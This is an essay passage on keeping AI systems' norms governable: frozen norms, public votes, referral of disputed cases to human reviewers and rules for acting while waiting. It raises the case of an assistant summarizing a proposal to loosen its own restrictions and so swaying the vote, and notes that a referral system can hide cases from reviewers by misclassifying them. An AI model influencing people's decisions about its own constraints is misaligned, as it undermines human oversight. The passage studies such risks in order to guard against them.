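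Freezing norms at a date would stop drift in all conduct, including practices too minor to prohibit, but it would also freeze unjust norms. If designers had copied the norms of a town whose doctors discussed wives' illnesses with their husbands, the AI would keep telling husbands about their wives' illnesses after the town's doctors had stopped. Dalrymple's plan partly addresses the related problem of policy lock-in by limiting how long the AI's top-level policy runs, perhaps to some number of decades. He says the limit should balance the harm of lock-in against the time needed to solve alignment more fully. An expiry date would let people correct bad norms, but anyone harmed by those norms would have to wait for it.

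A public procedure would guard against drift by letting norms change only through an open decision. Dalrymple's plan includes a review in which stakeholders receive reports on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it, then decide by a method such as a weighted majority vote. Ammann wants diverse groups to deliberate over which risks are acceptable, and mentions bargaining methods for combining their preferences. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page records a call for social scientists and lawyers to help keep such systems governable through representative deliberation. These are plans and research questions, so they don't show that the procedure works.

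A majority can still approve a norm that harms a minority, and the people with the most at stake may not take part, like the contributors who left Wikipedia because of harassment. A capable AI can also influence the voters. If citizens use an assistant to summarize a proposal that would loosen the assistant's restrictions, the vote may approve the drift it was meant to prevent. Keeping an AI system out of the preparations for a vote about it would be a partial safeguard.

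Referring disputed cases to people avoids having to settle every value in advance. Yi and colleagues similarly propose that an assistant consult its user. Ammann's program is developing ways for people to direct and audit the work of many AI agents, with tools that flag the decisions that need human judgment.

The number of cases limits this response. Suppose a system makes 10 million decisions a day and refers 1 percent of them. If each referral takes five minutes, reviewers need about 8,300 hours a day, or more than a thousand people working eight-hour shifts. The system would also choose which cases to refer. If it wrongly classifies a case as clear, as it might when a flow fits an unjust norm, no reviewer will see the case unless someone also checks a random sample of unreferred cases.

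Reviewers will also disagree, and with no time limit some referrals will come too late. The system therefore needs a rule for acting while it waits. For the cyclist, the rule should allow the operation, because a wrong refusal is fatal and a wrong operation usually is not. If asked to publish a patient's records, the system should wait, because nobody can make them secret again. A general rule would be to prefer the action that is easier to undo.

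Designers can combine the responses, since each suits a different kind of case. In the hospital, a fixed prohibition could rule out operating on a competent adult who is refusing at the time. A public body could write the emergency rule and revise it openly, while the doctor on duty decides how to interpret the card in the cyclist's wallet. A frozen copy of the norms would then be useful as a record rather than a rule. Every few years, people who do not work for the developer could compare the AI's conduct with that copy and ask whether anyone had chosen to make the changes they found.
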